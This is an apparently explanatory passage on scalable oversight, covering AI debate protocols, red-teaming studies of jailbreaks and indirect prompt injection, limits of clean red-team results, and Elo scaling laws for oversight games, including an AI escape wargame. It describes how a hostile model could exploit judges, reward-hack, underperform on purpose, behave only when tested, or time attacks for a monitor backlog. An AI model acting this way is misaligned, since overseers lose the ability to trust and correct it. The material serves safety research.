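- There must be a complete argument that people could check step by step, and it must be short enough to write out.
- The debaters must be able to predict human judgments accurately.
- Where human judgments vary, small shifts in them must not add up to a large change in the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues express the last condition with a number *K*. If the probability of each judgment shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion may shift by at most *K* points. The number of human judgments needed grows with *K*². Their example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, so human raters check the study. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

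They leave open what happens if the judge is consistently wrong about some questions. The length requirement is also a serious restriction. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of an argument that people can check may be far too long to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. Debaters would then have to split claims into parts again, which brings back the problem of hidden flaws.

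In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how wrong the estimate was.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so Alice gains very little from a flaw that neither debater can find.

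To win, an honest prover must be able to answer its own subclaims correctly and split the claim in a stable way, so that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't greatly change the conclusion. If no stable split exists, the protocol rejects a correct argument, which makes it less useful but not less safe. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability.

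The estimator's strategy may depend on the prover's, so the prover also has to commit to a strategy first. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. The paper describes the estimator's computing needs as comparable to the prover's, but in the paper's formula each extra subclaim per round multiplies the estimator's needs by more than eight, so the protocol is practical only if each claim splits into a few parts.

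Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove the first two of those requirements. Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half the papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. That is a quarter of the papers she relies on, since (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If Bob checks one of the papers she relies on at random, he has a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie, and ten tries would expose it about 94% of the time. If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one bad paper could overturn it, and Bob can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive.

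If checking a paper requires another debate of the same kind, the chances of catching a lie at each level multiply. With four levels and at least a 1-in-4 chance at each, one debate has at least a 1-in-256 chance of catching a lie, so about 770 repeats give a 95% chance. Checking every subclaim instead, with 99 papers at each level, would take about 96 million checks.

Bob's best strategy is now a fixed rule for choosing at random. It works whatever Alice does, so Bob doesn't have to outplan her, just as the overseer who randomly chose between payment code and reporting code didn't have to outplan anyone. But Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. Protocols will therefore remain unable to handle correct arguments that depend on every step being right, unless researchers can use some further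 structure in how people judge.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Early experiments mostly tested judges who lacked information the debaters had. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters could read a science-fiction story, while judges saw only the debaters' arguments and verified quotes. Model judges chose the correct answer from two options 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. When a single model argued for an assigned answer, a setup known as consultancy, model judges were right 54% of the time and human judges 78%. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

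Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks with judges of different strengths. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat a judge answering alone when the judge couldn't see the source text, but it helped little or not at all when the judge had the same information as the debaters. So debate's early successes came largely from giving judges facts they couldn't see, and are weaker evidence about whether debate can make up for a gap in skill.

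More recent work measures the skill of debaters and judges separately. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem and another criticize the solution. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The last column shows how much higher the judge scored with debate than with consultancy, on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally.

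| Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first three pairs worked on code, and the gap in solving ability doesn't explain which of them benefited. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's points. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing them, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken. With gpt-oss, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% in consultancy to 16–31%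 in debate. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and a simpler prompt cut the first pair's gain to 7.3 points. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, which is surprising because the theory behind debate depends on many rounds.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) kept the debaters the same and changed the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. They collected decisions from 507 people across five experiments. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% for groups that combined their verdicts by weighted voting.

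Debate clearly corrected some mistakes, but a single human judge was still not very reliable, given that guessing would score 50%. Among model judges without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. These models already knew most of the answers and had less room to improve than the human judges, so the contrast is weaker than the title suggests.

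### Training against a fixed judge

Those experiments used debaters that had not been trained against the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems using only rewards from a weaker, fixed judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held up much better. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic.

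The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. A single critique now protected the judge less well. Letting the solver answer the critique raised accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached with a single critique. More debate could therefore partly make up for a weaker judge, at least in mathematics.

They also tried a mild form of collusion with the weakened judge. They prompted the solver to give wrong answers, and the critic to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. The solver learned to ignore its prompt, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debate, although the judge made worse decisions. A prompt that conflicts with the reward is easy to train away, but a model's own lasting aim might not be.

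In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training will by default teach models to exploit the judge. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

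### Where debate assumes a weaker planner

Debate's main attraction compared with monitoring is that it doesn't assume the judge plans better than the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), it also held up better at a given Elo gap than the other three oversight games tested. But basic debate assumes that the honest debater's advantage from arguing for the truth is at least as large as any planning advantage the dishonest debater has. Doubly-efficient debate and random sampling relax this assumption for arguments that are short enough to write out or robust enough to survive a few errors.

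The judge still faces two strong planners at the last step. Training lets them practice against the judge thousands of times, much as the Go attackers practiced against a fixed copy of KataGo. A judge can withstand that when the only question is whether 15 is prime, but a judge deciding whether a study is badly flawed may have blind spots that neither the judge nor the developers know about.

The people who write the rules also have to do part of the planning. The word limit worked because the researchers noticed what the critic was doing and changed the rules. This was easy to notice because the critic won nearly every time. A debater that exploited the judge only on the few questions relevant to its goals would be much harder to notice, and the designers would have to anticipate the exploit to write a rule against it.

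## Red-teaming by people and models

People who design a monitor or a debate have to guess how a model might exploit it. They can also assign a red team to try to exploit it first. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that the term "AI red teaming" now covers a very broad range of practices, and two of them are easy to confuse.

In the first, the red team attacks the model to find its flaws. It might try to talk the model into giving forbidden help (jailbreaking) or hide instructions in a document the model will read (prompt injection). In the database migration, the red team would play an outsider trying to trick the company's coding model into leaking customer records.

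In the second, the red team acts as a hostile model to test the defenses around it. It would take the coding model's place and try to get a harmful script past the monitor, the audits and the engineers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an exercise of this kind from October 2026, in which the company's strongest models attacked the boundaries around its training systems.

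Attacking a model reveals its flaws only if the red team can outthink it, at least at its weak points. When the team instead plays the part of a hostile model to test defenses, the exercise shows that they are good enough only if the team's best plan is at least as good as the model's. A team can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, the people who learned to beat the Go program KataGo could not have taken its place in a match against a professional.

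### Attack success and the capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how success in attacking a model depends on the difference in ability between attacker and target. They used models as attackers because a model's ability is easy to measure. They took 22 open models, removed the safety training that would have made them refuse, and tested them against 29 target models, in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers used four methods that imitate human red-teamers and had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.

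The researchers measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. They converted each score *s* to log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which have no upper or lower limit. The capability gap *δ* is the attacker's value minus the target's, so it is positive when the attacker is more capable. If *p* is the share of requests on which an attack succeeds, the median curve across most of the targets is

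ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79.

Each extra unit of *δ* multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6. The strongest attacker scored 62% on the exam, so the curve predicts that it would succeed on 68% of requests against a target that scored 40%, 31% against one that also scored 62%, and 5% against one that scored 85%. A curve fitted to one family of open models also closely predicted the results for newer closed models from OpenAI and Google.

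Panfilov and colleagues then used the median curve to forecast how human red-teamers would do, assuming that a human would score 89.8% on the exam. The curve gives these values:

| Target's exam score | Capability gap for the human | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | +1.69 | 89% |
| 85% | +0.44 | 49% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 2% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% |

If this is right, human red teams will find fewer flaws in each new model, even if the flaws are still there. A developer therefore can't tell from a fall in the red team's success rate alone whether the model has become safer or just too capable for its testers to find its flaws.

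The forecast is much less certain than the measurements. No people took part in the attacks, and the four methods don't carry a trick that worked on one request over to the next, as people do well. The comparison behind the lower rows of the table is also questionable. The study included gaps that large, but only with weak models as attackers, and an expert facing a superhuman model may be in a different position from a small model facing a large one. Near the top of the exam, a one-point difference in score also changes the prediction a lot.

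The exam doesn't test planning either. Attackers' success correlated most closely with their scores in social sciences such as psychology, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion is part of the reason. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training.

Later tests partly support the curve. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), five attackers of different strengths tried to get one fixed model to write one-sided essays against the scientific consensus. The weak attackers got almost no such essays. On the two hardest topics, the stronger attackers did no better, although a weaker target model did write essays on these topics. So making the attacker more capable may stop helping once the target refuses firmly enough.

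*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used some of the same methods on much newer targets. The most effective one succeeded on 5.0% of requests against Claude Fable 5, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. These rates are low, as the curve would suggest for capable targets, but the newer Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, but those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks. Differences that large between leading models more likely come from the developers' safety work than from general ability.

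### A public competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which human attackers hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a code file. They won if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped analyze the results of a large red-teaming competition. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 participants attacked 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. The full paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), counts 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

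More capable models were only slightly harder to beat. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and the success rate against it was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. These results suggest that the capability-gap curve predicts the result for any one model poorly. They don't refute the curve, because the attacks were of a different kind and the models covered a narrower range of ability.

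The number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants were not running out of ideas when the competition ended. At a success rate of 0.5%, a red team that stopped after 100 independent attempts would have a 61% chance of finding nothing. A short test could also miss weaknesses in more recent models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, a red team that made 50 against GPT-6.2 Astra would find nothing about half the time.

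Attacks that beat strong targets often worked on weak ones, but the reverse was rare. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 on the other models, 44% to 81% worked, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, worked on Opus 4.5. A new model will therefore probably do well against attacks collected only from weaker models, so passing such a test is weak evidence that it can resist stronger attacks.

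Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But each attack had to work in a single turn, and most of the models ran with their reasoning turned off. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports an October relaunch with $300,000 in prizes.

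### Learning from earlier attempts

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) studied how much attackers gain from watching the defender. In their benchmark, an attacking model gets up to 15 rounds to make a defending model break a rule, such as never revealing a password. The attacker remembers every round, while the defender starts afresh each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles in 945 contests across 21 scenarios.

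| Defender | Attackers' success in round one | Attackers' success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test that allowed only one round would have found almost nothing wrong with any of them.

Extra attempts alone don't explain the difference. In a separate experiment, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers who also had 15 attempts but couldn't see their earlier ones won none. The first group also saw feedback from the scoring program, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful, but 11 against none is still a large difference. An adversary who adapts is much more dangerous than one who just keeps trying, and a red team that can't adapt will miss much of what that adversary would find.

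Memory also helped defenders. When the defender could remember earlier rounds, attackers succeeded in 17 of 54 contests, down from 31 of 54. This is a reason for the company's monitor to judge each script in light of the model's earlier ones.

The averages also hid opposite weaknesses. In a larger follow-up, attackers got a protected password out of Opus in 30 of 60 contests but never got it to accept a paper by citing made-up authority. Gemini gave up the password in 3 of 60 contests but accepted the paper in 26. An attacker that knows which model it faces can target its weakness, like the model in the earlier example that always picks the violation that audits miss.

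A model's score as an attacker depends on its willingness to attack as well as its skill. GPT-5.4 won 17 of its 315 contests as an attacker, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro won 38. Jain and colleagues note that models assigned to attack sometimes refuse, so a weak result may reflect poor elicitation rather than a lack of skill.

### What finding no failure proves

Suppose a red team runs 1,000 independent trials against a company's defenses and every attack fails. If the defenses fail with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. If the defenses failed more often than that, the red team would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. When there are no failures in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

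In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces the method to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million.

Attacks that never succeed in a small test may still succeed several percent of the time. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tried several published attacks on current models and had no successes in 40 trials, which is still consistent with a true success rate of about 7%. The attackers without memory in *Adaptive Adversaries* won none of 36 contests, and Jain and colleagues calculate that their true success rate could be as high as 9.6%.

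The bound works well for failures that don't depend on an opponent. In the ordinary migration, whether a forgotten script breaks doesn't depend on who is testing it. Against an adversary, the bound can fail in at least three ways.

An adversary can choose when to act. Suppose the monitor works perfectly except during one hour in 10,000, roughly once every 14 months, when a backlog makes it skip some scripts. A red team that runs 1,000 trials at random times has a 90% chance of never hitting that hour. A hostile model that can recognize the backlog can wait for it and succeed on its first attempt. The average failure rate is far below 0.3%, but that average doesn't apply to a model that picks its timing.

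An adversary can also have a better plan than any the red team thought of, and the 1,000 trials only sample the red team's plans. If the defenses stop all of those but not a plan that only the model would find, the true failure rate is zero against the red team and 100% against the model. A million more trials with the same team wouldn't reveal this.

Finally, the trials may not be independent. If the red team is testing the model itself, and the model recognizes the test and decides to behave, then all 1,000 results reflect one decision. They count as only one clean trial, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts a single strategy for the whole test, that strategy limits how much the trials together can reveal.

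### Strengthening the red team

The main reply to these problems is that a red team can have help in matching the model's planning. Testers can give the team a full description of the defenses, weeks to prepare and thousands of attempts with no penalty for being caught, while a hostile model might get only one chance. Testers can also train a model specifically to attack.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by having it attack a group of defending models while they learned to resist. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared several attackers against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could try attacks on the target first. GPT-Red did best. OpenAI's summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and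 humans in 13%.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, so its advantage over GPT-5.5 came from specialized training, not a more capable starting model. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their curve might miss such a jump. On ten tests of stealing data from a coding agent, the two models did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-Red kept succeeding on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 stalled. Specialized training can therefore make up for a considerable gap in general ability, at least for attacking models.

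OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's success rate on the competition scenarios fell below 4%, and every human attack saved from the competition failed. But GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on strong attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training. KataGo's defenses also worked best against attacks they had already encountered. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not.

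Using several different attackers reduces this risk. Early versions of GPT-Red often settled on a narrow set of attacks when they trained against a single defender, and training against many defenders produced more variety. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together discovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, though this took three times as many contests.

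Most of this evidence comes from attacks on models. When the red team has to play a hostile model, the most direct way to close the planning gap is to give that role to the model itself or a copy of it. This works only if the model performs as well as it can, and a model that opposed the testers might deliberately underperform.

Testers who lack a planner as strong as the model they are testing must rely on a weaker one with structural advantages. Extra attempts and time help a team that knows roughly where to look, and a description of the defenses helps it find gaps it would have missed. None of these advantages guarantees that the team will think of everything a better planner would.

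A stronger red team also makes a clean result more informative. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break unsafe defenses 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time. If that campaign fails once, the odds that the defenses are unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Testers using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that failures occur once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. But the testers have to know that the campaign would break unsafe defenses 90% of the time. They could estimate this by planting weaknesses in the defenses and counting how many the red team finds, although they can only plant weaknesses they have thought of.

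## From a skill gap to a probability of failure

The capability-gap curve from the red-teaming experiments converts a difference in ability into the chance that an attack on a model succeeds. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar conversion for oversight. They wanted failure rates like those regulators use for other dangerous technologies. For example, US nuclear regulators want the chance of core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

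The method treats oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary that tries to get past it. Each model plays both roles and gets a separate Elo rating for each. The usual Elo formula then predicts how often the overseer wins, using the difference between its overseer rating and its opponent's adversary rating.

Each model needs separate ratings as overseer and as adversary, because a model can be good at hiding things and bad at finding them. Separate ratings also reflect structural advantages, so if the rules favor the overseer, the overseer ratings come out higher than the adversary ratings.

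### General ability and skill at a task

These ratings compare only the models that played. To say anything about other models, Engels and colleagues needed to link skill at each game to general ability. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

They expected skill at a task to rise with general ability between two plateaus. A toddler who can't follow the rules of chess loses every game, and being slightly brighter doesn't help. At the other end, two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, however intelligent they are. If *g* is a model's general rating, its rating at the task is

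- *E*_low, if *g* is at most *g*₁
- *E*_low + *α*(*g* − *g*₁), if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *E*_high, if *g* is at least *g*₂.

The slope *α* equals (*E*_high − *E*_low)/(*g*₂ − *g*₁). With a slope of 0.5, a model that gains 100 points of general ability gains 50 points at the task.

Engels and colleagues checked this shape on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by adding 1 and then answering each move so that the two moves add up to 5, which brings the total to 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. The researchers had models write programs to play the game, then ran the programs against each other.

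As expected, the ratings were flat at first, then rose, then leveled off once models had found the winning strategy, though this pattern was less clear among the weaker models. The best models had higher ratings when going first than when going second, as expected from rules that favor the first player.

This is a fair test of the formula, but an easy one, because a perfect strategy for this game can be stated in one sentence. It doesn't show that an adversary's skill against a real overseer would level off within the range of ability that models are likely to reach.

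### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then tested 14 models on four games that resemble oversight more closely. In one of them, Mafia, one player secretly belongs to the mafia and the other five are villagers, who act as the overseers. Each night the mafia player removes a villager, and each day the survivors talk and vote to remove a suspect. The mafia and villager ratings both rose with general ability, but the villager ratings rose faster, so extra ability helped more with catching a liar than with lying. The researchers tested only this arrangement of players and warn that others might give different results.

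In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, which couldn't see the source text, was the overseer, and the debaters were the adversaries. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This held on three of the four sets of 20 questions, and on the fourth neither role improved much. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue whether or not they are true.

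In the code game, the adversary altered a correct program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong answer in a rare case. The overseer then judged whether the program contained a hidden flaw. Overseers had a clear advantage, since even the strongest adversaries won only about half the time against the weakest overseers. But adversaries improved faster than overseers as general ability rose. The researchers note that the flaws in the game were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people, and that real tampering can be spread over many files.

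The last game was a wargame about a fictional AI company. One model played the company's AI, which wanted to escape, and another played the monitor that had to contain it. Each side submitted five actions in each of five simulated months, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, adjudicated. More capable monitors did better. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* reports that the escaping AI's rating stayed mostly constant, although the researchers' online summary describes a slight rise.

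The flat line for the escaping AI is weak evidence that planning ability doesn't help an adversary. Models of all abilities tried similar strategies, and stricter rules that should have rewarded better plans hardly changed the results. The adjudicator also wrote the same fictional scientist into 12% of the games, so some outcomes may reflect its tendencies more than the players' plans. Engels and colleagues add that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

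### Slope and head start

Between the plateaus, each role's line has a slope and an intercept, which is where the line starts. The difference between the overseer's intercept and the adversary's is the overseer's lead, in rating points, when both have the same general ability. This lead is the overseer's structural advantage, like the extra rook in odds chess.

If the slopes are equal, the overseer's head start stays the same as models improve. It grows if the overseer's slope is steeper and shrinks if the adversary's is. Suppose overseers with a general rating of 1,200 have a 300-point head start over equally able adversaries, and each further point of general rating adds 0.2 points to an overseer's rating and 0.8 to an adversary's. The head start then shrinks by 0.6 points for each point of general rating and is gone at a general rating of 1,700. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend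 designing oversight so that the overseer has both a large head start and the steeper slope.

The code game is the only one where overseers could lose their lead this way, but the adversaries' steep slope may not last. More capable models won more often because more of their altered programs worked. Their working alterations were no more likely to escape notice than those of less capable models. Once a model's alterations nearly always work, it has little left to gain from making more of them work, so the slope should flatten. The rating seems to have measured programming skill more than planning against an overseer.

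### Nested oversight

An overseer that can't handle a large skill gap in one step might split it into smaller ones. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on up to the model people want to use. The company with the customer database might have its small trusted model check a mid-sized one, which would then check the company's best coding model. Every check has to succeed, because a hostile model that passes becomes the next overseer.

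So far this is mostly a plan. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that no leading AI company has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. These protocols are meant for overseeing models that may outperform their overseers.

Suppose both roles have a slope of 1, the final model is *G* points above the first overseer in general ability, and the overseer has a head start of *h* points. If the company splits the gap into *n* equal steps, the adversary's lead at each step is *G*/*n* − *h*. The chance that every step succeeds is

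P = [1/(1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *h*)/400))]^*n*.

With a gap of 400 points and no head start, the adversary leads by 400 points in a single step, and the overseer wins 9.1% of the time. Splitting the gap across two steps lowers the overseer's chance to 5.8%. The adversary then leads by only 200 points in each step, so the overseer wins each one 24.0% of the time, but it has to win both.

If the overseer has a head start of 400 points, a single step is an even contest. With two steps, the overseer leads by 200 points at each and wins each 76.0% of the time, so its chance of winning both is 57.7%. The chance of winning every step falls to 55.7% with three steps and 52.0% with four.

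| Overseer's head start | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 24.0% | 25.0% | 21.0% | 16.8% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |

At this gap, two steps beat one only if the head start is more than about 174 points. Extra steps eventually hurt because, however small the steps are, an overseer with a 400-point head start loses at least 1 in 11 of them, and those losses add up. Engels and colleagues show that when the overseer's head start is very large, the best number of steps is about *G* × ln(10)/400, or 2.3 for a gap of 400 and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500.

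A company would also have to repeat the procedure for each new generation of models. If every round has a 1% chance of failure and a failure is permanent, the chance of having had no failures falls to half after 69 rounds. At the 42% failure rate of the best chain with a 400-point head start, it falls below half after two rounds.

### The published success rates

Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to the lines they had fitted for the four games. They chose the best number of steps for each game and assumed that skill never levels off.

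| Game | Role that improved faster | Overseer's success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Hidden flaws in code | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Escape wargame | Overseer | 9.4% |

The rates generally fall as the gap grows, and the researchers summarize them as near zero beyond a gap of about 1,000. There are several reasons not to read these figures as forecasts, though they would be alarming if they were.

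The most basic is that they go beyond the data. The tested models had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points, and a gap of 400 was never observed. The models are also old. The experiments ended in April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o.

Debate's 51.7% is only 1.7 percentage points above what a judge would score by picking a side at random, and the curve for debate approaches 50% as the gap grows. Its lead over the other games at this gap is therefore little evidence of how well debate protects a weak judge.

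The rate for Mafia is probably too low. If the villagers ignore the conversation, vote at random and break ties at random, their chance of winning doesn't depend on how persuasive the mafia player is. When the game opens with a night, they have a one-in-five chance of removing the mafia player in the first vote and, if they miss, a one-in-three chance in the second. They win 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/3), or about 47% of games. When the game opens with a day, they win 37.5%. These results contradict Engels and colleagues' statement that random players almost never win the games other than debate. Villagers who expected to win only 13.5% of the time could do much better by voting at random. Random voting guarantees them a minimum win rate, much like the guarantee in the minimax theorem, but a line fitted to ratings can't show that minimum.

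Votes on chat answers are also a rough measure of general ability, since people may prefer an answer for its style. Any single score would tend to hide differences between types of game. *SocialGym* (2026) rates ten models on 18 social games. Its overall ranking is close to the ranking in the six games with hidden roles, but the ranking in other games can be very different. In games defined by a simple payoff table, like matching pennies, Gemma3-4B came second and the larger Gemma3-12B came last.

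Engels and colleagues prompted the models to act as adversaries instead of training them to, because many of the models are proprietary and outsiders can't retrain them. Prompted deception may be easier to catch than trained deception. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models instructed to deceive, and all four worked better on the more capable models. On models whose training had made them deceptive or secretive, every detector that didn't rely on a judge model did much worse. An overseer's slope measured on prompted adversaries may therefore be too optimistic.

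### Overseers that share blind spots

Multiplying the success rates of the steps is correct only if the steps are independent. Dependence between steps can raise the chain's success rate. If two steps that each succeed 76% of the time always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 76% of the time instead of 57.7%.

A more serious concern is that each overseer would resemble the model it checks. Nested oversight pairs models of similar ability, and a company would probably use its own models for most of the chain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models' mistakes are more alike if both models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. An overseer might then miss the same mistakes that the checked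 model makes, and a hostile model might easily predict the overseer's judgments. About two-thirds of the pairings among Engels and colleagues' 14 models were between models from different developers, so their ratings could overstate an overseer's chances in a chain built by one company.

Looking inside the models doesn't eliminate shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims, then compared their stated answers with readings from probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. With probes, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. But this was because the probes were more accurate, and the remaining errors were at least as correlated as before. Measuring shared errors also usually requires the right answers, which overseers often lack in real use.

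Protocols that split a question into parts have a related weakness. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that existing ones don't handle correlated uncertainties between the parts. If ten safety estimates all depend on one doubtful assumption, combining them as if they were independent gives false confidence.

### Which side improves faster

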